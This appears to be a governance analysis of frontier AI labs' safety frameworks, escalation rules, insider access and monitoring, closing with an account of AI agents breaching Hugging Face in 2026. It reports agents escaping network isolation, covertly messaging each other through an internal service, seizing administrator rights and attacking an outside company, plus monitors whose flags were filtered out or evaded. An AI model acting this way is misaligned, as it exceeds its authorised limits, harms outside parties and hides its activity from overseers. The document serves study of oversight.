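It is also debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule for models at the Critical level. The 2025 framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework contains no such standard, and OpenAI wrote in it that it expected to publish an update before any model reached that level. On 18 August it was still planning the update. The company never stopped all work on Astra, and it restarted the large training run four days before it publicly confirmed Astra's level.

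In OpenAI's defence, the halt applies once a model has reached Critical, and in early August the company only suspected that its model had. By the time it was sure, it had set new security requirements, and *Path to Astra* describes the safeguards it considered necessary. This can fairly be called specifying a standard. But OpenAI's own employees wrote that standard when the model was already finished and the company wanted to release it, a situation that setting thresholds in advance is meant to avoid.

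The evidence that the safeguards were adequate also came from OpenAI. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and further filters backed up those refusals. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never did. These are large improvements, but they don't show how Astra would behave in situations the tests left out. OpenAI promised to be clear about what remained uncertain.

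### Three stages and a "may"

OpenAI can also hold back a model for reasons other than a capability threshold. In late September the company decided not to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

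On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out a more general arrangement in three stages. In the research stage, the company trains and tests a model in sealed environments. Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for practical work, and external deployment begins when people and organisations outside the company get it. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

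OpenAI's safeguards change as a model moves from research to release, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet trust the model's behaviour, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. Before employees may use a model outside the sealed environment, it must be tested for how well it stays within security limits and how easily monitors can follow its reasoning. Release requires further evaluations and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders.

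The 2025 framework treated the second stage most lightly, but OpenAI now calls it a major change in risk. A model in internal deployment can reach the internet, the company's source code and its Slack messages. This access is hard to reconcile with information tenting, which requires human employees to be read in before discussing a secret project, because a model may have access to the place where they discuss it. OpenAI says it watches closely for models that send confidential information to unauthorised destinations. It would also need to prevent models from passing one team's secrets to another inside the company.

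OpenAI requires a review between stages but is less firm about who takes part. The determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. The "may" could cover both bodies, but 日本時事新聞 takes it to cover only the advisory group and treats the committee's oversight as a given. On either reading, a team could move a model from research to internal use without the advisory group seeing the evidence.

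This need not weaken the older rule. The 2025 Preparedness Framework makes the advisory group responsible for reviewing every deployment within its scope, including significant internal agents. OpenAI's separate 2026 document on its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of the company's approach. So the "may" could apply only to the many smaller decisions that the Preparedness Framework doesn't cover. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* is just as loose about timing, stating that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". Companies have legal reasons to avoid promising more than they must, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI at around the time of the November post. If review is optional, though, nobody has to listen to an employee's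 warning.

Safety cases could matter more than the reviews. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The aviation and nuclear industries already rely on them. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced, which may mean early versions of that documentation. Such a rule would restore a check that disappeared with the 2023 triggers, one made during training regardless of plans for release.

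Any employee can now also put forward a suspected incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group decides when people disagree about disclosing it. Simple cases should become public within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. These deadlines cover public disclosure after a model has misbehaved, but no similar deadline applies when an employee thinks a model has become much more capable. Not every internal dispute stays inside these channels. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn put their concerns in an open letter to the board, its safety committee and the advisory group.

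The only fast and specific escalation rule in these documents covers alerts from the monitoring system. Since August, an alert that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary goes immediately to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue.

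On 20 September a model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the run. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the teams took several times longer than it allowed. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It now has a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This will help much less if the September delay came from deciding whether to stop the run rather than from shutting it down.

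## Anthropic: capability reports and limits on internal access

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By 2025 the company had a set procedure for deciding whether a new model was safe enough to deploy. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. A rewrite in February 2026 left them in charge but changed what they read before deciding and how soon the board hears about their decision.

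### The route before 2026

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required full testing after a fourfold gain in effective compute, the adjusted measure of training that OpenAI also used in 2023. It also required full testing after six months' worth of later improvements, such as better prompting or fine-tuning (extra training for particular tasks). Anthropic measured these improvements by time because it had no good way to estimate how much they added. A secret method of improving an existing model would therefore lead to a test within six months, even if nobody on the project called it a breakthrough. The officer could also order full testing at their discretion.

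The testers had to use versions of the model without safety training, since refusals could hide its capabilities. They also had to try to match the resources of a realistic attacker. The company then compiled a Capability Report, in which it argued that the model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not make that case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, by strengthening safeguards and assessing the model again. OpenAI reasoned similarly about Astra in August 2026.

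The chief executive and the officer received the report and made the final decision. If they chose to deploy, they had to send their decision, the report and any feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "before moving forward". The trust is an external body that Anthropic also consults about changes to the policy. Neither the board nor the trust had to approve the deployment, but both would hear of it in time to object. When a model needed stronger protection, a Safeguards Report followed the same route.

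The officer also approved training decisions, reviewed major contracts, oversaw resources for the policy and interpreted its unclear passages. Staff could anonymously report suspected breaches to the officer. This concentrated a lot of power in one employee, since the person who approved a model would also handle complaints that the approval broke the rules. The officer had to tell the board promptly about any breach that posed material risk, but only complaints about the officer's own conduct could go straight to the board.

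Few rivals had anything comparable, though. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive risk officer, while the median was zero. Its overall score of 34% was the highest of the twelve. These scores measure written commitments, so they don't show whether the officer ever stopped a launch.

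Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy, and the October 2024 entry lists several lapses from the first year. One round of tests finished three days late. More seriously, some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, that can reveal abilities a simpler test misses. The company judged the risk to be low. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, saying the shorter one led to rushed work. It may well be right, but the change also meant that an unnoticed gain in capability could go untested for twice as long.

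### What the 2026 rewrite kept and replaced

Version 3.0, a rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic had amended it four times by July. The table compares the last version before the rewrite with version 3.4 (2026).

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | A Capability Report, plus a Safeguards Report where needed | A Risk Report covering many models |
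| When | After a fourfold gain or six months of improvements | Every three to six months, with extra analyses of some models |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, with one exception that needs board and trust approval |
| When the board and trust hear | Before the company moves forward | Promptly after the decision |
| If the company can't rule out a threshold | It treats the model as having crossed it | It explains whether it believes the model has crossed it |

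A Risk Report covers every public model, along with any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research are significantly greater than those in earlier reports. Anthropic does not publish one with each release, but if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis. For an internal model, it has to do so within 30 days of determining that the risks are significantly greater. If staff spend two months debating whether they are, the analysis could come three months after the first warning.

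The board and the trust lost their advance notice but gained a veto in one case. A company may argue that its model adds little danger because rivals' models would pose the same danger anyway. If this argument, known as marginal risk analysis, plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both bodies must approve the Risk Report. The veto is sensible here because commercial pressure makes the argument tempting. However, the policy doesn't say who judges whether the role was major. The officer makes judgement calls on interpretation, so this one may fall to one of the two people whose decision would need approval.

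The rewrite also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.4's governance section omits two smaller commitments from 2025: to run exercises for incidents, such as having to pause training at a threshold, and to notify the US government when a model needed more than baseline protection. Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents, so some of these commitments may continue elsewhere.

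Anthropic now sets goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap instead of listing the safeguards that each future threshold will require. All full-time employees receive the roadmap, and the public gets a redacted version. One goal is to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. Another is for Anthropic's own red-teamers to become better at finding ways round its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic describes these as public goals that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments. By April 2026 it had reported meeting two of its earlier goals.

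GovAI, an AI-governance research centre, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that its view of the rewrite went from rather negative to more positive. It came to see the roadmap and the Risk Reports as valuable for transparency, although both still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself.

### Deciding that a model has not crossed a threshold

On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the old thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. But it wrote that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

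Under the 2025 rule, a company that couldn't show a model was below the threshold had to treat it as above. Anthropic maintained that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but still published a Sabotage Risk Report on it. The report gave readers much of what they would have received if the model had crossed the threshold, when the company would have had to make a similar case explaining the risks from a model with aims of its own and how it had reduced them. However, the rule's requirement to treat a model as above the threshold depended on whether the chief executive and the officer were in doubt.

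Version 3.4 no longer includes the entry-level threshold. One replacement covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with grave later consequences. Another covers automated research, but at a much higher level. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

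Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that some customers received in April 2026, includes an internal survey and examples of the model performing worse than the company's researchers. Employees who work with a model every day know its weaknesses well, but their employer wants to deploy it.

The same system card separates evidence about chemical and biological weapons into two threat models. CB-1 concerns helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 concerns new weapons. Under version 3.4, a model reaches the threshold for new weapons if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The biological evidence includes red-teaming by experts and two trials of how much the model helps people, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario. CB-1 and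 CB-2 also have separate automated tests.

The policy sets no pass mark for these assessments because Anthropic thinks it can't yet specify which tests will be decisive. Anthropic also revised the definition for new weapons in May 2026, so verdicts from before and after that change are based on slightly different definitions.

Anthropic must obtain outside review of these judgements only when a Risk Report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and leaves out so much that public readers couldn't assess its conclusions. A model could therefore gain the ability to help design new biological weapons without triggering this requirement. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request a review even when the requirement doesn't apply. It must also approve the reviewers.

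### Who may object, and who knows enough to

Any staff member may report a suspected breach of the policy, by name or anonymously. Under the 2026 policy, they can choose between recipients, including the officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member can receive it. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to protect people from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update that includes unproven reports, but it is notified promptly only when a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. An internal policy from February 2026 also lets employees ask informally about a possible breach, which should help people who aren't sure they have seen one.

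As at OpenAI, this gives staff a right to report broken rules but doesn't require anyone to report a surprising gain in a model's abilities. The 2025 policy also promised staff a way to raise concerns about the models' overall risk, which would have covered an alarming test score even if nobody had broken a rule. Under version 3.4, the clearest way to raise such concerns is through the internal feedback that Anthropic collects on a Risk Report before the chief executive and the officer approve it.

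Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share the unredacted report with all staff who had regular clearance. It then lowered the requirement to at least 200 employees, and now gives everyone else with regular clearance a lightly redacted version. The company said that some facts could be material to the risk assessment but sensitive enough to need more compartmentalisation, especially as it grew.

Anthropic's policy sets a minimum of 200 readers, and it would be hard to hide a serious danger from that many people. But the policy doesn't say who chooses them or require any of them to work on evaluations, so a list made up mostly of people who train models would satisfy it. The invented project with thirty insiders had the same problem and set no minimum number of readers.

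### Attackers, defenders and challengers

Anthropic's teams don't fit neatly into red and blue. The Frontier Red Team, which is part of both the policy and research organisations, does some of each. Alignment researchers audit models for hidden faults, and some of them read what the monitoring system flags. Safeguards work mainly addresses misuse by users, for example by filtering what a model receives and writes. The security team protects the model weights and reviews changes to infrastructure. In 2025 Anthropic expected that meeting its security standard would require roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks.

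Anthropic also has an internal Stress-Testing Team. The company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of Mythos Preview, says that Anthropic shared the passages it had removed from the public version with this team and with technical employees more broadly. Anthropic also planned to ask its internal and external reviewers whether the removals were appropriate. The team's role here is closer to auditing than to red-teaming.

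The Responsible Scaling Policy sets no reporting line for any of these teams. It requires internal experts to draft the Risk Report and the company to seek criticism of it, but it does not require the critics to have a manager outside the research organisation or their own access to the board. If the Stress-Testing Team reported to the head of research, its members might do honest work, but they would be criticising the person who decides their promotions.

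### Who can reach the weights

A second employee must approve any request for access to Anthropic's model weights or other sensitive resources, so one stolen password or one dishonest person should not be enough to gain access. Because the weights take up several terabytes, limits on outbound data make copying them out slow and easier to notice. Employees' devices run only software that the company has approved, which can stop malware however it arrives. Staff log in with physical security keys, and anyone with privileged cloud access must do so again every hour.

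Training methods are harder to secure because staff can memorise them. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans to restrict access to training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings of a training run) through several clearance levels and job-based permissions. It also planned research tools that would let people work without direct access to the weights. The company called its plans non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place.

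Anthropic claims that its security protects model weights against unsophisticated insiders and most attackers who don't work for a state, such as criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies. The claim doesn't cover state hackers who use new methods of attack, or "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. It therefore excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights. Two-person approval makes theft harder for these employees, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it will stop them.

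In May 2025 the company widened this exclusion, which had previously covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) than from theft. For automated research, it worried mostly about sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require theft.

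That argument is reasonably strong for those two dangers but much weaker for cyberattacks. A model that can break into computer systems is valuable to a single buyer, and Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as very capable at cybersecurity.

For models that automate research, the 2026 policy recommends controls strong enough to constrain a company's most privileged engineers and even its chief executive. Anthropic recommends these controls for the whole industry but does not commit to adopting them alone.

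In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modelled a generic AI developer from public material, including Anthropic's. They found that companies describe their access controls in some detail but don't say who sets the policy those controls enforce. They stress that each company may well have such a person. But outsiders can't tell whether that person is also responsible for meeting a launch date.

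### When the insider is a model

Anthropic's staff use Mythos Preview widely for coding, research and security. The model cannot manage access controls, but staff occasionally give it relatively sensitive internal access. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review focused on alignment before using the model more widely as an agent internally.

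Anthropic has since acknowledged that when it first deployed the model internally, it did not know how much risk the model posed. The most worrying behaviour in early use appeared during complex work inside the company, and the evaluation suite had not revealed it. A one-day review would probably have missed it too, unless the reviewers could recreate that kind of work. After seeing the behaviour, Anthropic changed the model's training.

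Anthropic also has other AI models check much of what its agents do. One monitor flags about 1% of the activity it checks, a second stage discards 95% of those flags, and researchers review around 50 cases a week across the whole system. When Anthropic inserted five staged attacks into a day's traffic, the second stage passed on four. But in two real incidents, Mythos Preview deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. A monitor flagged both incidents, but the warnings never reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks the second stage filtered them out because it looks mainly for more dangerous behaviour. In the audit of planted saboteurs, too, a problem was detected and then lost when the results were condensed.

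A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitors and found a strategy they almost never caught. Anthropic believed Mythos Preview was unlikely to discover such weaknesses unaided, and kept the details out of the public report so that future models wouldn't learn them in training. This is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy means most outsiders can't check how severe the weaknesses are.

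When someone notices strange behaviour, they report it on the company's internal Slack, and staff decide how much effort to spend investigating. Anthropic described no deadline for this and had not evaluated how well the investigations work. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for serious alerts gives the people on duty much less discretion.

After Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic extended this monitoring to most other internal work by its frontier agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that the company was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

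## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: written rules and reported practice

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all rewrote their safety frameworks between April and June 2026. The table groups their current rules by the five parts of a reporting duty. The rules come from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026).

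| | Trigger | Person obliged | Recipient | Deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | An alert threshold set slightly below a critical level | Nobody named | An unnamed "governance function"; in some cases a government | None | A response plan: usually new safeguards, sometimes a new alert threshold |
| Meta | A set score on simple tests, or signs of relevant abilities during training | Director of Alignment and Risk | Chief AI Officer; authorities "as appropriate" | None, though very rapid gains call for "expedited" updates | More tests; for hacking, the planned deployment waits |
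| xAI | A new release, a serious incident, or reason to doubt the last assessment | "Risk owners" | Nobody named inside; authorities when the law requires it | A full assessment at least yearly; legal deadlines for incidents | Possible extra tests, restrictions or a shutdown |

### The early warning

Google DeepMind runs what it calls early warning evaluations before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It doesn't name the team that runs them. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, its term for a capability threshold. The alert threshold has to allow for how much a model might improve before the next full assessment. After later rounds of training, staff check whether the model has improved enough to need another full assessment.

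An alert starts the response before anyone has confirmed that the model is dangerous. If the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level, the response may include moving the alert threshold. This is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but someone with a launch date to meet would also prefer it, and the framework doesn't say who decides.

For automated AI research, Google DeepMind can also use evidence from its own work, because it doubts that outsiders would try harder than Google to speed up research with its models. A model reaches the first critical level only once people have used it to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, so a useful warning has to come earlier, from the alert threshold.

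Meta uses nearly the same wording but suggests a measure. Progress counts as accelerating if, over 18 months and in several fields, a model reaches top scores on at least two new benchmarks per field within six months of their publication. Outsiders could check much of this, but the signal may take 18 months to appear.

Meta's rule for hacking is the most specific trigger in the three frameworks. Testers give a model simple challenges, each with a single target and few defences, and count a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model that solves at least 75% in any category is provisionally "high" risk for the planned deployment. Meta then holds that deployment until it has tested the model on harder tasks, such as breaking into a realistic company network. This comes close to a breakthrough report, because a suspicion is enough to delay deployment.

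Meta doesn't apply the same automatic hold to its other risk areas, though. Its test for internal use is also weaker. Meta assesses the base model without the extra tools it adds when testing its public products, but employees doing practical work will probably give the model tools.

xAI promises a full assessment only once a year. It "may" run smaller ones at certain points, such as when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that its grounds for accepting a model's risks have changed. A surprising gain in capability could count as such a reason, but xAI doesn't have to test for one.

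The December version of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) cited outside assessments that placed its models below a human professional at hacking. In a version six months later, xAI wrote that frontier models in general could already give meaningful help with developing exploits and carrying out attacks. Neither version explains when xAI changed its view or whether an internal warning prompted the change.

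### Who hears about it

Of the three companies, only Meta names the jobs of the people who decide on risk levels and deployment. The Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the assessments under the Chief AI Officer's supervision, and the two assign each model's risk level. One passage of the framework allows either of them to approve deployment, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.

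The Chief AI Officer is Alexandr Wang, who also leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to his company profile (Meta, *Alexandr Wang*). He still held the post when Meta released an updated model in July (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). Wang therefore runs the lab, supervises the person who assesses its models, and helps decide how dangerous they are. Separation of duties exists to prevent this arrangement. Meta also has a mandatory risk review before launches, a governance team that checks the company's practices, and a board that oversees compliance, but the framework doesn't say whether any of them can overrule him.

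In April 2026, Meta was still developing a procedure for staff to report breaches of the framework and specific, substantial dangers to the public. The second category could cover an alarming test result, much like the channel in Anthropic's 2025 policy. Staff would be able to report anonymously, and Meta promises to protect people who report breaches in good faith. However, every report would eventually reach Wang, the director and the governance team, which would make the procedure awkward for an employee who disagrees with Wang. Anthropic's policy instead lets staff take a complaint about its responsible officer to a board member.

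Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the "appropriate governance function" must accept a model's remaining risk before most external releases. The framework's governance section is a single paragraph that calls responsibilities "clearly defined" without saying who holds them. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes version 3.1 as an improvement overall but calls this section thin. A company as large as Google almost certainly has a detailed internal chart of who approves what, but the framework doesn't include it.

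xAI lists "employee escalation" among the ways its risk owners may learn of a threat, but doesn't describe where an employee should go. The December version was clearer. It let staff report breaches anonymously, promised protection from retaliation, and mentioned whistleblower protections for people who warn government agencies of imminent threats. The June version omits all of this. xAI may still have an internal channel, and employees keep any protection the law gives them, but the framework no longer tells them that they can use it.

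All three companies leave themselves considerable discretion over telling governments. Google DeepMind "aims" to share information if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. If the company judges its safeguards sufficient, that condition isn't met, so a government might hear only about dangers Google had failed to contain.

Meta's written commitments go further. It says it will regularly assess catastrophic risks from its own use of frontier models and give authorities a summary where appropriate. It also promises expedited updates after any "unprecedentedly rapid" gain in relevant capabilities. Few of these frameworks promise to report a capability gain before any incident. But Meta doesn't define "unprecedentedly rapid" or "expedited", so a company could honestly describe a large jump as in line with the trend. xAI promises only to send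 authorities its incident reports when the law requires it.

### Access inside the company

Meta keeps some of the tests that determine a model's risk level away from the teams that train it. This guards against spoiled tests without limiting what evaluators may know about the model. Meta's published reports on new models are supposed to describe how much access internal and external evaluators had and how much time they spent. Meta announced the first of these reports, on its model Muse Spark, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

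It is harder to tightly restrict access to a model's weights while people are still building the model. Meta admits that the security needed in the most dangerous cases is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because development needs a broader team to work with the model. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop development in those cases. The new version replaces "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations", and Meta now promises heightened access controls only as far as they are technically feasible and "commercially practicable". A company that wants to keep developing a model could argue that almost any serious restriction is commercially impracticable.

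Meta's rewrite made it easier to carry on with a model rated high-risk or critical, but it also widened those categories. Under the old version, a model qualified only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Now it has to "substantially contribute" to one, at least for most purposes, so more models should qualify.

Google DeepMind's updated security recommendations include dedicated insider-risk teams and background checks for people with sensitive access. The next security level, which Google DeepMind recommends for models that accelerate AI research, is the first to include measures to stop one person from reaching the weights alone. Google notes that its actual security often exceeds these recommendations, so it may already require a second person's approval for access, as Anthropic does.

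The larger gap concerns employees who run models without copying them. Google DeepMind requires approval for high-risk internal uses when the danger comes from automated research or from a model that might evade oversight. For weapons and hacking, it requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, and it considers background checks and ordinary access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by insiders. But OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them for hacking, so requiring hacking safeguards only before external deployment is too late.

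xAI uses encryption, role-based permissions and monitoring to protect its weights, and now names insiders among the threats it plans for. It has dropped an earlier promise to review risks such as a model evading oversight before extensive internal use.

### Scores for documents

Framework rules can look stronger or weaker depending on which passages a reader picks, so a systematic comparison helps. Stelling and colleagues scored each company on 65 weighted criteria covering how it identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. They published every score with quotations, reasons and suggested improvements. The median company scored 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying each other.

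Independent oversight was especially weak. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all scored zero for having an executive risk officer, as did every other company except Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most also scored near zero on finding previously unknown risks, for example through open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers not already on a list. A test for known hacking techniques won't reveal a new kind of capability, and staff can't report a capability they haven't noticed.

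Stelling and colleagues grade the companies' documents, not their conduct, and mostly check whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is. The grades are also out of date because all three companies have since revised their frameworks. Meta now names a director responsible for risk, which might earn it some credit, although that director works under the head of the lab.

xAI's changes are harder to score. The company has replaced its text twice since xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) appeared in August of that year. In its December 2025 comparison, METR did not list xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development or rules on how often to test. The June 2026 version has a yearly assessment and says xAI will continue development only if the risks are acceptable.

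But xAI also removed its numerical limits. Under its December rules, it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and was dishonest less than half the time on a test of lying under pressure. The second limit was very lenient, but an employee could at least cite a failed score. An employee has much less to cite when the standard is "acceptable" risk.

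In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a broader rating, moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh, with a failing grade for xAI.

### What insiders learn

*How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI-safety group Redwood Research, tries to estimate how much employees of frontier companies actually know, which written access rules don't show. Buck, an outsider who often talks to staff at these companies, guesses that working at one would be about as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The staff he asked gave a similar median answer. He also guesses that, despite some compartmentalisation, being a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between someone like him and the company's chief executive. These estimates are informal, and he would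 like somebody to do a proper survey.

If he is roughly right, many employees know enough to notice that something is wrong, but they may still not know the one fact that matters. Buck argues that secret algorithms have historically been the least important kind of inside information for safety, which counts against the worry about the hypothetical thirty-person project. But he makes an exception for the training method behind o1, a model he says OpenAI kept secret for ten months. He also expects secrecy to increase if one company pulls ahead and is under less pressure to release its models.

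Some of the most useful inside knowledge isn't formally secret. Buck and Anders want to know how people react to evidence that a model has undesirable aims and whether they would make good decisions under pressure, neither of which can be learned from a framework.

Silos also prevent a safety team from directly auditing restricted projects it can't enter, so it has to persuade someone on each risky project to run the checks and send back the results. That person works for the project being audited, may not know what the auditors would have looked for, and has their own deadline. A company could avoid this by clearing a few auditors for every project, but those auditors would become attractive targets for a thief.

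Removing the silos would solve only part of the problem, because information spreads poorly in any fast-moving organisation with more than a thousand people. An evaluator may be allowed to read every project's documents and still not know which one to open. Someone on the project has to tell them, and none of these three frameworks requires ordinary employees to do that.

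## How reports travelled after AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on OpenAI models, which OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. OpenAI staff had noticed something wrong three times in the seven weeks before the attack, and each time they treated it as less serious than it was. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and METR published an independent investigation. Together they give an unusually full account of what a frontier lab's employees saw before an incident and what they did about it.

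### Three warnings before the attack

OpenAI intended most of its agents to work alone in sealed environments, and many to have no internet access. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Around 26 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory this way and agents accessing the internet against the rules. These two behaviours, which the team saw on a small scale, made the July attack possible. The report doesn't name the team or say whom it told.

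On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. They found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

The alarm had worked, and the responders understood much of what was happening. OpenAI doesn't explain why they gave the advice they did. Perhaps aggressive behaviour looked normal in a hacking test. If so, they needed a rule to distinguish a model attacking its assigned target from one attacking the laboratory itself. The agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before, and they kept using them until 4 July, when their traffic took the service down.

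The outage led to a formal security incident. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that agents had taken control of Artifactory. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' messages mattered, although staff had come across the board in May and again in June. The rebuild had wiped the board, and agents set up a new one on 8 July.

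OpenAI reported one problem quickly. On 6 July, a day after opening the incident, it told JFrog about a flaw in JFrog's product Artifactory. Security teams have established practices for whom to tell about software flaws and how soon. OpenAI seems to have had nothing comparable for the discovery that supposedly isolated agents were working together. It concedes in its report that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The agents carried on after the responders repaired the software.

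Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. The company's blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have" and lists weak escalation among the causes of the attack.

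### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI also used automated monitoring, which didn't depend on one team alerting another. Its models write out their reasoning as they work, and other models check that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Before the attack, these monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the ExploitGym tests. Earlier in the year, the two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring during tests.

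The monitors would have had a lot of material to read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. More than 50 agents had found the board within a few hours of the first message. Some discussed in plain English whether they should be doing this. In reasoning that OpenAI quotes, one agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized".

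Most of the activity came from an internal prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used. The company had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Anyone who knew about this training had more reason to take the message board seriously, but the technical report doesn't state whether the responders knew. It also doesn't cite secrecy rules as a cause, and an ordinary failure to pass on information could explain everything that happened. Still, the responders may have been in the same position as the evaluators in the hypothetical thirty-person project.

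### The victim went public first

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, then announced it on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible but not which model powered it. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, *TIME*, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it learned of OpenAI's involvement.

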